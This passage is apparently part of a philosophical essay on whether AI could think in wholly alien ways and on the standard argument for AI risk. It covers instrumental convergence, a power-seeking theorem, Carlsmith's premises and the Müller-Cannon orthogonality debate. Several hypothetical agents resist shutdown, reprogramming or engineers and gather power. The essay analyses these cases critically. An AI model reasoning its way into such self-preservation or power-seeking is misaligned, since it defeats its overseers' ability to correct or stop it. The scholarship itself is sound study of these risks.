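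The agreement that charity requires is also mostly about mundane facts. Two people who both believe that there are boats, that water is wet and that it is daytime can still disagree strongly about politics or God. Davidson says his method is meant to give disagreement enough common ground to make sense, not to eliminate it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Davidson's argument is hard to apply to something that doesn't talk. Daniel Dennett's version, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), depends only on successful prediction. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings and what it can detect, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires,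 and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

A chess computer can pass Dennett's test without using language. But the intentional stance still assumes considerable rationality. If a system's beliefs had no connection with its surroundings, or its actions had no connection with its aims, the stance would yield no useful predictions. We would have to predict its behavior from its design, as we do with a clock, or from physics, as we do with a landslide. A system that reasoned in a wholly alien way would therefore not count as having a mind under Dennett's test.

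Passing the test doesn't show that a system is like us internally. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can summarise a language model's choices with a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how strongly the model prefers them, without learning what inside the model produces those choices. Likewise, they point out that a label such as "self-preserving" may describe an action well even if nothing inside the model corresponds neatly to self-preservation.

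### Nagel's limited species

Thomas Nagel objected that arguments like Davidson's make reality depend too heavily on what we can think about. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he points out that some people can never understand things that others know. For example, a person whose intellectual development stops at the level of a nine-year-old can't come to understand general relativity. Nagel then imagines a species in which everyone is like this, with a language we could translate into part of ours. If a philosopher among them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, he would be right, even if a cleverer colleague argued that the suspicion was meaningless. Nagel thinks that other beings might be able to understand things we never could, just as we would understand things this species couldn't.

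This seems to me a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that nothing could lie beyond human concepts. But it isn't an example of a wholly alien mind, because Nagel's limited species would share our beliefs about food, weather and falling rocks, and we could talk to them about these things. Davidson can accept a gap of this sort, because he allows that translation can fail in places as long as the rest of it works. AI hasn't clearly given us a case like Nagel's yet. AlphaZero found chess concepts that were new to humans, but grandmasters could learn them.

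### Alien contents and the problem of stating a rule

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, apply this debate to AI. The content of a thought or an output is what it represents, and they call a content alien if we have no way to express it. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed an AI medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. The AI identifies a crucial factor and gives some instances of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. It might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" in a way that leaves us not knowing what kind of thing to look for.

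They make two objections to Davidson:

- We might recognise that a system is intelligently sorting things into categories, try to translate it, and find that none of our categories sorts things the same way.
- Translation in Davidson's style needs beliefs, desires or rational action to work with, and an AI might have none of these.

The case of the mysterious factor supports the first objection, but the AI's reasoning is again only partly strange, since we know that it is classifying things and can see which birds it picks out. The second objection is more radical, but if a system has no beliefs or desires and does not act rationally, it is unclear why we should call it a mind. Cappelen and Dever were also thinking of systems such as GPT-3, an early language model that only produced text. An AI agent that revises its plan when a step fails gives an interpreter far more evidence.

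Alien contents would cause a practical problem for safety rules. Cappelen and Dever give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If an AI has no concept of injury or harm, we can't give it that rule, however obedient it is.

They suggest two ways around this. One is *bridging*, or finding a concept the AI has that plays roughly the role "harm" plays for us. A good candidate would depend on facts about human flourishing. Suppose the nearest match were something like damage to living tissue. A rule against that would forbid stabbing people, but it would also forbid surgery and permit fraud. Bridging could give us a usable rule, but someone would have to check for cases where one concept applies and the other doesn't.

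The other way is *integration*, which means learning the AI's concept and adding it to our language. We could define a new word, "gloobish", as whatever the AI picks out when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy, because we would have a word without understanding what it applied to. It would be a particularly bad way to state a safety rule. If we ordered the AI never to do anything gloobish, the order would forbid whatever the AI itself classified as gloobish.

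Current language models are probably much closer to us than a wholly non-human mind would be, since they learn from text in which people constantly talk about harm. But Cappelen and Dever warn that an AI's output can look like an English sentence without having that sentence's usual meaning. A developer who trains a model on a written constitution should therefore test what the model treats as harm in unusual cases, as well as whether it uses the word "harm" fluently.

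### Xeno-representations and the cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models might already contain distinctions that humans have no concepts for. They call an internal distinction a *xeno-representation* if the model represents and uses it but no adequate human concept exists for it. The definition leaves open whether any xeno-representations exist.

To show that there is room for them, the researchers compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. This is called a cardinality argument because cardinality is the mathematical term for the size of a set:

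1. At a given point in its processing, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ). Let *Z* be the set of all the states it could be in.
2. A yes-or-no distinction divides these states into two groups, so we can identify it with the subset of *Z* that gets a "yes". The states in which the model is representing Paris form one such subset. The set of all possible distinctions is therefore the set of all subsets of *Z*, written P(*Z*).
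3. People describe things with finite strings of symbols, whether in words, formulas or code. We could arrange all possible strings in one endless list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there are no more describable distinctions than there are whole numbers.
4. Suppose that the numbers in *z* can be infinitely precise, so that *Z* is infinite. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. P(*Z*) is therefore too large to fit on any numbered list.
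5. So some distinctions between the model's states have no finite description.

Cantor's method shows why the list in step 4 must leave something out. Suppose we number the distinctions on any such list, and number some of the states as well. We can then define a new distinction that gives state 1 the opposite answer to the one distinction 1 gives it, state 2 the opposite answer to the one distinction 2 gives it, and so on. The new distinction differs from each one on the list for at least one state, so it can't be on the list.

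Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has only a finite number of states, *N*, and 2^*N* possible distinctions. In principle, we could describe any distinction by writing "yes" or "no" for each state. But nobody could write out that list for a network of only 300 on/off units, because it has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which scientists usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

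The argument shows that there are vastly more possible distinctions than people could ever describe, but not that trained models use any of the others, which Pierucci and colleagues say is an empirical question. Almost all of these subsets are arbitrary collections of states. To count as a representation, a pattern has to vary reliably with something across different contexts and affect what the model goes on to do. The same counting argument applies to a human brain, or even to a glass of water if we idealise the positions of its molecules in the same way, and nobody would conclude that the water has thoughts beyond our understanding.

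Having no finite description is also different from having no human concept. Any distinction that a real model draws has at least one finite description, the model's own code and stored numbers, so no real model can use the distinctions in step 5. We need to know whether models use distinctions that have no description short and meaningful enough for a person to understand, and counting can't settle that.

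To find out whether a mind could reason in a wholly non-human way, the researchers propose looking for internal patterns that appear reliably, change the model's behaviour when altered, and that people still cannot label consistently. This is a sensible test, though a pattern might also lack a label because nobody has thought hard enough about it. The examples in their catalogue are hypothetical.

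The closest evidence they cite is about communication. In experiments by Kottur and colleagues, AI agents that learned to cooperate developed signals that worked almost perfectly for their task but were hard for people to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that began with human language could drift away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. So AI systems can develop codes we can't easily read, but those codes may still carry ordinary messages, just as wartime ciphers often concealed weather reports.

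### What a system needs in order to steer the world

Suppose an AI sets out to cut off a city's water supply. It has to distinguish open valves from closed ones, keep track of which it has shut, and detect and respond when engineers reopen one. Its actions also have to fit the fact that shutting a valve stops the flow. It might sort valves by a property no engineer has thought of, plan in steps nobody could follow, or pursue this goal for a reason that makes no sense to us. But if its internal states don't track the valves, or its actions don't depend on those states, the water will keep running.

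What it says about the valves matters less. If it called every closed valve "open" but still cut off the water, we should conclude that it uses "open" to mean closed, just as we did with the friend and the yawl.

Any system that reliably steers the world towards an outcome must therefore, like us, at least track the relevant facts and fit means to ends. This conclusion is weaker than Davidson's but safer, because it doesn't depend on his claims about truth and translation, or on the system thinking in anything like sentences. The system's concepts, methods and goals could still be very different from ours, as long as the differences don't interfere with the steering. But a system that shared nothing with us could bring about a particular outcome only by luck.

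The necessary overlap also grows as the AI's goals become more ambitious. An AI that only has to shut valves needs to be right about pipes. One that also has to stop the engineers from noticing must be right about what they look at, what they already believe and what would make them suspicious. In the podcast study's argument about alien minds, the AI dominates humans because they fail to understand it. That could happen, but only if the AI understood humans rather well.

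### Great harm without an agent

A defender of the extreme claim could drop the claim that the system is an agent and argue, correctly, that a wholly alien system might do terrible damage without aiming at anything. The smallpox virus, which has no beliefs or desires, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, apparently because it had misclassified sunlight on clouds as launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system wasn't trying to start a war, but it could have started one if its reports had triggered an automatic response.

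Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that helps guide the global economy and whose outputs are probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. It doesn't act or update its beliefs in anything like the way humans do, but stock markets react to its outputs. If it guided the economy well through changing conditions, it would have to be tracking the economy somehow, and Dennett would probably treat it as an agent. But it could also guide the economy badly and cause a recession before anyone had worked out what its outputs meant.

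A group of systems can also cause harm that none of them intends. Pierucci and colleagues discuss the risk that models which each follow their own rules will produce a bad result together. For example, several shops might each use a lawful pricing program that never communicates with the others. If every program learns that cutting prices sets off a price war, prices could stay high at every shop, although no program has that goal.

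Two of the four premises that could complete the bare alien-mind argument aren't needed for every kind of catastrophe. A system can be disastrous without being goal-directed or having goals that conflict with ours, if it is powerful enough and nobody corrects it in time. Strange reasoning can make correction harder in these cases too, since people are slow to fix a fault they don't understand.

A wholly alien system could be dangerous in the way a faulty reactor is, but warnings about alien minds usually describe something more like a rival, which responds to what we do to stop it. Viruses fall in between, because they can evolve to evade our immunity but can't plan ahead. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox by tracing cases and planning where to go next, and the virus couldn't plan around them. Similarly, a wholly alien system controlling a power grid might black out a city, but if an engineer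 managed to disconnect it, it couldn't work out how to get back in.

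## The danger that follows from ordinary means-end reasoning

Every day, people notice an obstacle to an aim and look for a way round it. An AI that worked out how to reconnect itself to a power grid would be doing the same. The standard argument for AI risk relies on AI systems reasoning in this way. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can behave harmfully. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the two theses about goals on which the argument now rests, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

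In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot that only wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. More computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist a change that made it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The robot has no reason to reject these plans, because its goal gives no weight to anyone's life or property.

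Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will appear unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of goals, but we wouldn't normally say anyone has a drive to do it.

### The argument in steps

The standard argument goes roughly like this:

1. *Orthogonality.* A very capable AI could have almost any final goal, so its capability doesn't guarantee that its goal is good for us.
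2. *Instrumental convergence.* For a wide range of final goals, it helps an agent to stay in operation, keep its goal, become more intelligent, and gain technology and resources.
3. *Capability.* Some AI system will be able to do these things even if people try to stop it.
4. *Conflict.* People need many of the same resources, and they may try to switch the system off or change its goal.
5. So unless the system's goal gives enough weight to human interests, it will have both a reason to act against us and the ability to do so.

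Bostrom concludes only that we can't assume an AI whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would leave people alone. It might cooperate with us as long as cooperation produced more digits. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying us, it would turn on us immediately, without any change in its goal.

The orthogonality thesis is only that a capable AI could have a bad goal, so the argument also needs an account of how it would come to have one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point to the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Their version of the argument also includes an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and soon becomes far more capable than humans.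 That would make the capability premise true, but an AI could also become powerful gradually, or because people put it in charge of things.

### A human would draw the same conclusions

None of these steps specifies how the AI thinks. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and leaves aside whether a fully rational agent would also choose good goals. He allows for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. The argument would apply equally to that system and to a person.

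Imagine a billionaire who wants to own every surviving copy of a rare stamp and cares about nothing else. He hires bodyguards because he has to stay alive to collect stamps. He tries to get richer so that he can outbid other collectors. He refuses therapy that would cure his obsession, because he would then stop collecting. If a museum won't sell him its copy and he is sure he can get away with stealing it, he steals it, and if a guard is in the way, he has the guard killed.

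We can follow every step of this reasoning. Most real stamp collectors reason the same way he does, but they don't behave this way because they have much less power and care about other things, such as the guard's life. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro compares the chess robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands why such a robot should avoid being turned off, and can explain it to his friends.

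However, an AI might value its own survival only as a means to its goal, while humans usually value staying alive for its own sake. An article in Scientific American describes a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Bostrom adds that software can make exact copies of itself, so it might not mind losing one copy if another with the same goal carried on. Such indifference would be strange in a person, but only because people can't copy themselves.

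The standard argument also depends on AI being somewhat predictable. Bostrom presents instrumental convergence as a way to predict some of what a superintelligent system would do, though not its exact methods, even if we knew almost nothing about its final goal. If its reasoning were so alien that we could predict nothing about the means it would choose, we would lose our grounds for expecting it to seek resources or resist shutdown.

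### When gathering resources pays

Gathering resources first can improve an agent's chance of reaching its goal, but it doesn't always. In a made-up example, an agent that pursues its goal directly succeeds with probability 0.5. If it gathers resources first, there is a 0.1 probability that someone catches it and shuts it down. If it isn't shut down, it succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is better than the 0.5 it would have by pursuing the goal directly.

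With these odds, gathering resources is the better choice whether the agent wants to cure a disease, win at chess or do something pointless like covering the Moon in tinfoil. The method of calculation doesn't matter either, so a general working with a pencil should reach the same answer as a language model that adds by two parallel routes.

Now suppose the goal is urgent, so that success after the delay is worth only 0.6 as much as success now. Gathering is then worth 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.432, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should pursue its goal directly. The agent does the same kind of calculation as before, but its goal now includes getting the result soon.

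More generally, let *p* be the chance of succeeding directly, *s* the chance of surviving the gathering step, *q* the chance of succeeding afterwards, and *d* the share of the goal's value that remains after the delay. Gathering is better when *s* × *q* × *d* > *p*. With the numbers above, *d* has to be more than about 0.69, so gathering is better only if the delay loses less than about 30% of the goal's value.

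Bostrom recognises limits of this kind. Agents that care much less about the future than the present may not think it worth investing in new technology. Agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may not try to, and an agent that arrives late may find its rivals have already taken everything.

He also warns that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check that there are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would keep checking as long as nothing else served its goal better. Even a slight preference for saving electricity would eventually make it stop, so the danger here comes from a goal that gives no weight to saving resources.

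### The theorem about optimal policies

The chess robot and the paperclip maker are only examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result about which actions are best across many possible goals. They used a standard mathematical model called a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- A finite number of *states*, the situations the agent can be in.
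- A set of *actions*, with fixed probabilities that each action will take the agent from one state to another.
- A *reward function*, which gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal.
- A *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *optimal* policy earns as much reward as any policy could.

The researchers define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A state therefore gives an agent more power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. Their formula for the power of a state *s* is:

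POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

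Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has power 1/2, because that is the average of one random number. If the agent can instead settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues then count how many reward functions make each action the best choice. In an invented example, a robot will spend the rest of time in one of three states: switched off, in a library or in a garden. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six ways to assign them, and being switched off gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the robot does better by avoiding shutdown. If there were a hundred alternatives to shutdown, and all 101 states had different rewards, shutdown would be best in 1 of every 101 assignments.

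The proof relies on swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state the agent could settle in makes that other state best. So for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least as many of these rearrangements as accepting it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to stay alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

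The theorem is a good reply to the claim that people expect AI to seek power only because they confuse machines with humans. Its agents have no human instincts. They avoid shutdown because staying on leaves them more possible futures to choose from.

But it would be a mistake to treat the theorem as a forecast of what trained AI systems will do:

- It covers optimal policies in a finite model where the agent can see what state it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that real systems usually see only part of their situation and that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it.
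- "Most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, each counted equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and they could deliberately give shutdown a high reward. The researchers accept this, though they suspect that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.
- The theorem about shutdown is for agents that maximise average reward. The results for agents that care less about later rewards need symmetries that are hard to find in realistic environments.
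- Seeking power needn't harm anyone else. The researchers conjecture that agents who care a lot about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet understand formally when this would happen.

### Valuable to have or worth pursuing

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that power and resources would be valuable to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them, given the costs, the risks and its alternatives. Being a billionaire, for example, would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become one. The argument for AI risk depends on the claim about pursuit, but its defenders often support only the claim about value.

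In the numerical example, having resources raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, but trying to get them risks failure and may cause a harmful delay. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring advanced technology first would be irrational for this AI because it would delay the milk.

Gallow then asks what to expect from a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we know nothing about what she wants. He gives every complete way the world could turn out a number for how much she likes it, and supposes that these numbers are random and independent of one another. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. For example, if she can either seize a supercomputer or sit quietly, she is as likely to prefer the worlds where she sits quietly as the ones where she has the supercomputer.

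He does find three weaker biases:

- *Leaving less to chance.* The value of a gamble is an average of good and bad outcomes, so it tends to be middling. When Sia has several options, one with a certain outcome is more likely to come out on top, and also more likely to come last.
- *Keeping her desires.* This supports one of Bostrom's predictions.
- *Having more choices later.* Sia leans towards acts that leave her more to choose from.

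The tendency to keep more choices open resembles the result about optimal policies, but Gallow warns that it isn't the same as a tendency to seek power, resources or survival. For example, a diner who picks the restaurant with the longest menu has more choices but no more power over anyone. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

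Gallow's even odds and the shutdown theorem are compatible because they apply to different choices. In the theorem, the agent cares about which final state it reaches, and avoiding shutdown lets it choose among many. In Gallow's one-off case, Sia has no later choices to make, so she gains nothing by keeping her options open.

Both results also average over randomly chosen goals. Gallow accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. Training could make convergence weaker or stronger. An AI trained to run quick errands would have little reason to acquire power, while one trained to make a company profitable over ten years would have obvious uses for money, information and continued operation. So the convergence premise depends mainly on which goals developers train into AI systems,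 and less on how many possible goals would favour power.

Some defenders have told Gallow that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. He replies that how bad a downside is depends on what an agent wants, so this claim assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. This is a good reply when the downside is delay, since some agents don't mind waiting. But the chance of getting caught depends on the agent's skill. To change the illustrative numbers, suppose a more capable agent survives the gathering step with probability 0.99 and then succeeds with probability 0.95. Even if delay cuts the goal's value to 0.6, gathering is now worth about 0.56, which is more than 0.5.

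However, a more capable agent would presumably also be better at pursuing its goal directly. If its chance of direct success rose to 0.9, it would do better to pursue the same urgent goal immediately than to gather resources first. Greater capability therefore makes power-seeking more attractive mainly for goals that remain difficult even for a very capable agent, or that have no natural end, such as winning as many games as possible.

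Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also challenge part of the convergence thesis in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If the chess robot stops caring about chess, it isn't failing to pursue its goal, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about what counts as irrational. But a robot that learns on Thursday that someone will reprogram it on Friday still wants to win at chess on Thursday, and it can foresee that it will win fewer games after being reprogrammed. That seems to give it a reason to resist.

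In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to "promote" a goal. One common answer is that something promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor the main alternative can support dangerous convergence. His challenge applies most directly to claims about nearly all goals. For a particular agent with known options, such as the one in the numerical example, we can compare its chances of achieving its goal with and without the resources.

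### Whether capable agents must maximise something

The numerical example assumes that the agent compares its options by multiplying each outcome's probability by its value. Omohundro thinks that sufficiently powerful AI systems will tend to behave this way, whatever their original design. In his talk, he appeals to a theorem from economics about *utility functions*, which assign a number to each outcome based on how much an agent wants it. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

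According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that its preferences aren't circular. People often call results like this *coherence theorems* and usually combine them with arguments that an agent that breaks the conditions will lose out by its own standards.

Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will keep driving from one city to the next, wasting time and energy without ever being better off in her own eyes. Competitors can exploit such flaws, which puts pressure on people and companies to become more rational. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would go further, looking for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet and fixing those it could fix without using too many resources.

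Bostrom is less convinced, and he discusses a related argument about beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She is willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both for £1.20, and she will get back £1 whatever the weather. But Bostrom points out that people who don't expect to meet such bookmakers, or who never bet, have little to lose from beliefs like these, and correcting them takes effort that may not be worthwhile. An agent therefore has no general reason to remove every inconsistency.

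The theorem's conditions are also open to question. One is that an agent can rank any two outcomes. But a sensible agent might be unable to rank two very different careers, and could still avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it had already turned down.

Even if an agent meets every condition, we can't learn from the theorem what its utility function is about. The woman who drives between cities might love driving, in which case each trip makes her better off and she isn't irrational. A robot that waves its arm until somebody unplugs it, and never resists, is harmless, but it is also coherent, because it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function that gives its highest score to that behaviour.

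Coherence theorems don't show that capable agents must maximise anything in the sense that matters for AI risk, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can choose the function afterwards. Danger requires an agent that cares about how the world turns out over a long enough period for power to be useful, and we need other evidence to show that an AI system cares about this.

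### Planning and strategic awareness

A defender of the standard argument can accept all of this. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay on the second species argument, set out a more detailed version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He deliberately avoids relying on the idea that AI systems maximise a utility function, and he focuses on systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
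- *Agentic planning.* They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Their model of the world represents reasonably accurately what would happen if they gained power over people and their surroundings, and kept it.

His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
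2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power.
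6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's rough estimate in April 2021 was a 5% chance that all this would happen. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10%.

An ordinary chess program lacks strategic awareness, so it doesn't act like Omohundro's robot. The program represents pieces, squares and legal moves, but not its power supply or the person who might switch it off. Preventing a shutdown would help it win more games, but it can't choose a plan it can't represent. Omohundro's robot has a similar goal, but it also represents the plug, so it can plan to stop someone from pulling it.

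Carlsmith's version also avoids the problem of random goals, because it doesn't depend on whether most possible goals would favour power. It requires only that some of the systems developers actually build have problematic objectives, understand that power would help, and meet a situation in which seeking it looks worthwhile. Gallow's warning still applies, because an AI may see that power would be useful and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. But if companies use huge numbers of these systems in many different situations, it is much more plausible that a few will decide to seek power than that any given one will.

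This argument is easier to defend, but its conclusion is weaker. Carlsmith estimates that the risk is serious, whereas Gallow was attacking the stronger claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Defending that claim would require showing that dangerous objectives are common in practice and that people usually fail to notice or correct them.

Humans can also have every property on Carlsmith's list. A general planning a coup, for example, has capabilities, makes plans and understands what power would let him do.

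### A difference in consistency

An AI might pursue its goals more consistently than people do, and the standard argument may still have a use for this difference. People often fail to do what their own goals require. A man who is saving for a house may spend the money on a holiday, and a conspirator may lose his nerve the night before a coup. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to correct such lapses and become "more and more rational". Bostrom's point about the bookmaker suggests a limit, since an agent has no reason to fix a lapse that sets back its goals less than the repair would.

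If an AI turned out to be more consistent than we are, it would differ from us only in degree. The man who spent his savings accepts the same standard of consistency, and that may be why he feels foolish afterwards. Meeting that standard doesn't make a goal good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* entry distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to intend from what they ought to intend.

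Still, a difference of degree can matter a lot in a long plan. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plan has 50 steps and fails if the agent neglects any of them. An agent that follows through on each step 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing the plan, while one that follows through 99.9% of the time has about a 95% chance. Such reliability would make an AI with a bad goal much more dangerous than an equally clever person with the same goal. It would also make an AI looking for a cure for malaria much more likely to find it.

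## Whether reasoning well includes choosing good goals

A stamp collector who has a museum guard killed to get a stamp chooses an effective means. Most people would say his thinking goes wrong because he never asks whether a stamp is worth a man's life. People sometimes question their own goals. A lawyer may decide that money matters less than she had thought and retrain as a teacher. The AI in the standard argument seems different. It reasons brilliantly about how to get what it wants, but it either never considers wanting something else or considers it without effect.

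If reasoning well includes choosing good goals, the argument that advanced AI is dangerous may depend on a difference between the AI's kind of reasoning and ours after all. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word "intelligence" hides this difference, and that the argument fails once we notice it.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument to two premises:

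1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal.

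An argument that switches between two meanings of a word is invalid. For example, every river has banks, and banks lend money, but it doesn't follow that every river has something that lends money. Müller and Cannon argue that the problem remains even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because premise 2 would then hold only for the instrumental part, and the AI's other abilities might still push it towards some goals and away from others.

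The argument therefore needs one meaning throughout, and they try both.

If the intelligence in question is general, an AI that surpasses us at everything should also surpass us at reflecting on goals. Even a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to question that goal and stop. A defender of premise 2 would have to say that the AI couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the new ones.

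Now suppose the intelligence in question is instrumental. Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their game, but they threaten nobody because, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, they can't think beyond the board. Müller and Cannon call this ability "widening the frame", where the frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a child may widen the frame further and let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game.

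Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that, in the standard argument, an AI can reason far beyond its immediate task but not about whether its goal matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently it can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

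They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, but they accept that a powerful, merely instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with. He thinks it would sometimes reflect on them, but expects it to revise them rarely or never.

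His example is an AI whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal:

1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one better.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. It will almost always produce more paperclips if it keeps wanting to produce them.
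4. So it keeps its goal.

An agent can sometimes serve its current goal by adopting a new one. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because that leads to more paperclips. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others verify this, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it.

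Häggström also answers the complaint about the Go program's thoughts by arguing that an AI might be able to consider whether a claim is true without being able to conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes it harder, for instance, to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. The Go program can consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility". If negative utility means winning fewer games, the claim is false, other things being equal. If it means breaking more of the Ten Commandments, the program can conclude that the claim is true and carry on, because keeping the commandments isn't one of its goals.

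He thinks people are more flexible partly because we don't clearly know our final goals, if we have any. His closest human parallel to the paperclip maker is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The parallel is weak because many addicts hate their addiction and would gladly lose the desire. The stamp collector, who refuses therapy, is more like the paperclip maker.

### Whether the reply removes the equivocation

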